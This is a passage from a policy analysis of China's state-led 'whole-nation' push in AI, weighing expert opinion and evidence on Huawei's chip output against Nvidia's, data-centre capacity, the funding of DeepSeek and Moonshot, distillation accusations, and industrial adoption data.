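Analysts also disagree about what prompted Xi to apply the new whole-nation system to AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute saw the move as a "direct response" to American technology controls and to the fear of falling behind. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* likewise treats the emphasis on a self-sufficient AI industry as a fairly recent reaction to American policy.

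In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. She noted that the readout did not mention reasoning models, agents, AGI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She took the choice of lecturer as another sign that these developments did not especially interest the Politburo. She cautioned that this was only a brief glimpse of the leadership's thinking, and that Chinese regulators were clearly paying attention to the newer systems.

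Toner is probably right about the content, and Triolo about the urgency. Groenewegen-Lau notes that Xi called for self-reliance in core digital technologies as early as 2016, several years before the American sanctions. Toner's observation also bears on the claim of foresight. If the leadership had little to say about language models more than two years after ChatGPT, the Party's choice of technologies is less likely to explain China's progress with them, although silence in an official summary is weak evidence.

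### Critics in China

Chinese experts criticise the system in public, but they tend to question how officials run it, not the Party's leadership. One of the frankest is Mei Yonghong, a former science ministry official who became an executive at the genetics company BGI. In a speech from late 2024, translated in The East is Read's *BGI's Mei Yonghong on China's past, present, & future*, he said the government had done too many things that it "couldn't do well". He blamed it for scattered and duplicated research and for rewarding scientists by the number of papers they publish.

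Mei's best example is the car industry. State-owned carmakers achieved little despite decades of support, while companies such as BYD and Geely succeeded abroad after being excluded. He wants the new whole-nation system to rely much more on markets. Yet he also asked for special state help for companies on American blacklists, which include BGI.

He also argued that the United States has its own whole-nation system. The Apollo moon programme involved more than 3,000 institutions, and the space agency NASA gave the rocket company SpaceX early funding and a large order. Li and Yu (2023), of Fudan University in Shanghai, agree that governments in developed countries also organise major missions within market economies. The ability to mobilise is therefore not an advantage in itself. They also think China's own past offers few suitable models, partly because the old projects had no real limit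 on cost.

The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes growing scepticism about AI among Chinese academics, engineers and commentators. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong considers China's innovation system relatively weak despite state efforts to fund basic research. But he suggests in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* that resilience may matter more than breakthroughs in a long rivalry with the United States.

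The Stanford economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, accept that the Party can mobilise huge resources and produce a success like DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union did with the Sputnik satellite. But they argue that an industrial revolution needs one invention after another, which depends on independent courts, private investors willing to take risks and customers with money to spend. China instead has weak demand and falling prices, which they blame on the Party's control of the economy.

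Their point about demand is strong, and Chinese planners partly concede it. Their claim that industrial revolutions begin only under advanced democratic capitalism is weaker, because it rests on very few cases and eighteenth-century Britain was hardly a democracy in the modern sense. A country can also gain much from technology that others invented, which is roughly what Loke thinks Beijing is counting on.

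Cheng Shi, an economist at China's largest bank, sees the state's control over financial capital as a key to China's eventual victory in AI, according to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about politics and will outlast any evidence. Four parts of it are factual:

1. Has concentrated state effort narrowed the gap in advanced chips, or has it reached the limit that Schaefer describes?
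2. How much did the companies behind China's leading AI models depend on state money, computing power and orders?
3. Does the joint planning of electricity and computing centres give those companies capacity they can use, or does much of it stand idle?
4. Is AI spreading faster in China than in countries with less central direction, and does it make the companies that adopt it more productive?

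## What the evidence shows on chips, models and adoption

Chips are the fairest test of the new whole-nation system, because Xi made them a target for concentrated effort. Progress in electricity, AI models and the everyday use of AI is harder to credit to the system, because private companies and ordinary industrial policy also contributed.

### Chips

The state has provided the money. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase from 2014, 204 billion in its second from 2019, and 344 billion (about $50 billion) in its third from 2024. The fund buys stakes in chip companies, and in June 2026 it became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). State-owned companies are also setting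 up their own funds, including a $737 million fund from the insurer China Life (Feng 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, the Big Fund was originally meant to help China supply 40% of its own chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

China's official chip production figures are a poor measure of its AI chip output. Chinese factories made 279.8 billion chips in the first half of 2026, 23.1% more than a year earlier, according to China Information News, the newspaper of the national statistics bureau. That total counts a washing-machine chip worth a few cents the same as an AI processor worth $20,000. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them this year. At the pace of the first half, that is one chip in every 370,000, so the national figure would not visibly change if Huawei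 doubled its output or stopped production.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses a better measure. It calculates how many Nvidia H100 chips, first shipped in 2022, would match the rated computing speed of each newer chip, then multiplies that figure by the number of newer chips produced. It estimates Huawei's production mainly from how much memory the company could obtain.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
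|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision calculations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Data its memory can move per second | 4 terabytes (950DT version) | 8 terabytes |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. These figures exclude other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon. They also don't account for software, where Huawei is weaker, or the links between chips, where it is strongest. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks, but has not published the measurements needed to judge how well it would perform.

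Many of Huawei's chips also depend on foreign parts. Fast AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to supply data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made memory of this kind. Another 750,000 use a slower type that Chinese companies can supply, and the remaining 510,000 or so rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

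SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about the processors themselves. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to Huawei. Both estimates can be right, since a processor is of little use without memory.

Huawei's production has nearly doubled from 800,000 chips in 2025. By 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand, Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei's domestic supply, down from 73 times. But Nvidia's lead in speed per chip is likely to grow from about seven times to 17.5 times next year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. The main obstacle is the advanced lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. The United States restricts their sale to China, and Chinese versions probably won't arrive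 until after 2030. Schaefer's view that the state can do little more to speed up chipmaking therefore looks right for processors, at least in this decade, but less convincing for memory, where more factories would help.

China has not really concentrated its resources either. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all developing AI chips, and all want the same scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of output from CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, will fall from 75% this year to 65% in 2028. Competition may well produce better chip designs, but it also divides memory, the scarcest component, among several companies.

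Huawei is doing much better inside China. Its chief, Eric Xu, said its chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate the market for AI servers. But these gains are a poor measure of quality, because the US and Chinese governments have both kept Nvidia's better chips from Chinese customers.

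Washington began allowing sales of one such chip, the H200, to China in 2025, but Beijing has let in only small numbers. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, so on Epoch AI's scale the chips in Hong Kong could do about two-thirds as much computing as all the AI chips Huawei will make this year.

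Chinese AI companies plainly want Nvidia's H200 chips. AsiaOne reports that the price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered over 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. At list price, those orders total more than $35 billion, or roughly two-thirds of the third phase of the Big Fund, China's state chip investment fund.

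Beijing has partly relaxed its restrictions on importing Nvidia chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first Nvidia H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland. Officials reportedly want companies to use Nvidia chips to train new models and Chinese chips to run finished ones.

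China's AI chip industry is the result most fairly credited to the new whole-nation system. Without state money and a protected market, the industry would probably be much smaller, and few countries could have replaced even this much of Nvidia's supply. But American export controls also helped create Huawei's market by forcing Chinese companies to look for another supplier. And for now, the policy makes computing scarcer and more expensive for the AI companies it is meant to serve.

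### Electricity and computing power

China's strongest material advantage is electricity. Yu puts its energy capacity at twice that of the United States. Abundant power makes Huawei's weaker chips more useful, because a company that can afford the electricity can make up for slow chips by running more of them.

A data centre in the "East Data, West Computing" programme is under construction in Qingyang, in the western province of Gansu, according to China Information News. It will hold more than 8,800 racks of equipment and draw electricity directly from solar farms at the edge of the Tengger Desert. The developers expect to save over 100 million yuan a year on electricity. In Zhengzhou, a centre with tens of thousands of Chinese-made AI chips already serves customers in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen through a national network.

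These figures cover what China has built or plans to build, not how much of it is in use. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centres backed by local governments were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. Thousands of data centres had appeared within a few years, and central officials had begun to restrict new ones and plan a network for selling unused capacity. This overbuilding is the clearest case in AI of the duplicated investment that Xi warned about in January 2026.

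That estimate is now more than a year old, and demand has risen sharply since. Yet some centres can sit idle even when computing power is short. Training a large model takes thousands of fast chips working together in one place, and a half-empty centre with a few hundred older chips can't do that. Better scheduling would help with smaller tasks, as Schaefer suggests, but those centres still couldn't train the next leading model.

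China's power supply owes much to state planning but less to the new whole-nation system, because the country was building power stations and long-distance transmission lines for its factories and cities well before AI companies needed them. The surplus power is less useful for AI while chips remain scarce.

### Models

In August 2026, soon after the Beijing start-up Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the state-run newspaper China Daily published *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026). The article said people in the industry widely believed that Chinese models' gap of six to 12 months with the United States had "been largely closed", but it cited no test results for this.

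Independent measurements point to a smaller change. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It combined scores from many benchmarks and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each new American level of performance. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones, and the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

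Even so, a lag of some months is remarkable for companies with so much less computing power. Chinese developers see the shortage as a serious handicap. At a closed forum in Beijing in January, one speaker described the contest as "rich versus poor", according to Asia Society's *China 5* (2026). American companies have enough computing power for risky experiments, while Chinese companies need much of theirs to keep existing products running. One participant said another obstacle was a research culture in which people prefer safe projects and visible rankings. He put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within three to five years at about 20%.

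### Who paid for the models

Private companies paid for most of this work. Alibaba finances its models from its own business, and in February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than the entire third phase of the Big Fund. Alibaba was also the largest early backer of Moonshot, paying about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. Venture capital firms supplied much of the rest of Moonshot's funding. The state helped both companies mostly in indirect ways, such as by training engineers at public universities and providing a reliable power grid. The value of this help is hard to estimate.

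DeepSeek, the best known of these companies, relied mainly on its founder's hedge fund and took no large outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, contributed 1 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). This was about 2% of the round. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, was expected to put in 20 billion yuan, and the internet company Tencent 10 billion. The state fund holds a stake of about 0.28%, according to company records cited in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

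The terms of the state fund's investment in DeepSeek matter more than the amount. 金融界 reports that the fund received voting rights and could sell its stake at any time, while the other outside investors received no votes and could not sell for five years. The fund's stake is too small for its votes to decide much on their own, but the exception suggests that the state wanted a formal position in the company more than DeepSeek needed the money.

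State-owned companies played a larger part in the next funding round, in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. The telecoms operator China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the money, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL supplied about 9.6% each. The round valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan, and China Mobile's stake works out at a little over 1% of the company.

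State investors arrived about a year and a half after DeepSeek's success, so they cannot explain it. The chip policy does not explain it either. When DeepSeek tried to train a later model, R2, on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The state's best claim to a share of the credit is that it educated many of the people DeepSeek could hire. But public universities do that in many countries, and it is very different from the Party choosing a technology and mobilising the nation behind it. The state's contribution to DeepSeek's future models will be harder to judge, because state companies now own part of DeepSeek.

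### Distillation

Some American officials attribute China's progress to distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, rather than to the Party or the Chinese market. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same capabilities independently. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

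The importance of distillation is disputed. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American view supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese companies would rather have credit for their own engineering.

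The steady lag of several months fits the idea that Chinese companies learned heavily from each new American model, but a shortage of chips could produce the same lag. Companies in many other countries can buy access to the same American models, yet very few have come as close to matching them. Distillation probably helped a good deal, but it needed skilled engineers and large computing budgets to work this well. To the extent that it helped, the credit goes to private companies and their American rivals, not to the new whole-nation system.

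### Adoption

The China Daily article also argued against judging Chinese AI by "isolated benchmark scores", because China's distinctive strength was applying AI across its industries. This is close to Loke's view that Beijing expects to win through adoption. Judging Chinese AI by adoption, however, means relying on much weaker data.

The AI Plus target of 70% adoption by 2027 can't be checked properly without a denominator, and official media mostly publish counts. By the end of 2025 China had more than 35,000 "basic-level" smart factories, over 7,000 "advanced-level" ones and more than 230 at the "excellence" level, according to Chinascope's *Xinhua* (2026), a summary of an article by the state news agency. These figures count the factories that have earned an official grade, but don't measure how much AI each one uses or whether it produces more as a result. Local officials also have a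 reason to award grades generously when their superiors want to see progress.

Some reports describe results. The steelmaker Shougang cut the time to check a production plan from an hour to a few seconds and improved its detection of safety hazards by 60%, according to China Information News. In Hebei province, four people manage more than 70 blueberry greenhouses with the help of sensors and a computing platform. These gains may be real, but they are selected successes, with no comparison to similar businesses that did not use AI. Checking a plan faster also does little for output if the furnace limits production.

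Other figures don't measure AI adoption directly. Buyers at the World AI Conference in July signalled intended purchases worth about 20.4 billion yuan, 25% more than the year before. The same newspaper attributes over 40% of China's economic growth in the first half of 2026 to "new drivers", but that category includes high-end manufacturing and modern services as well as the digital economy, so the figure doesn't show how much AI contributed.

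A proper test would compare output per worker over several years at similar companies that did and did not adopt AI. Comparisons with other countries should use the share of companies that have adopted AI, not the total number.
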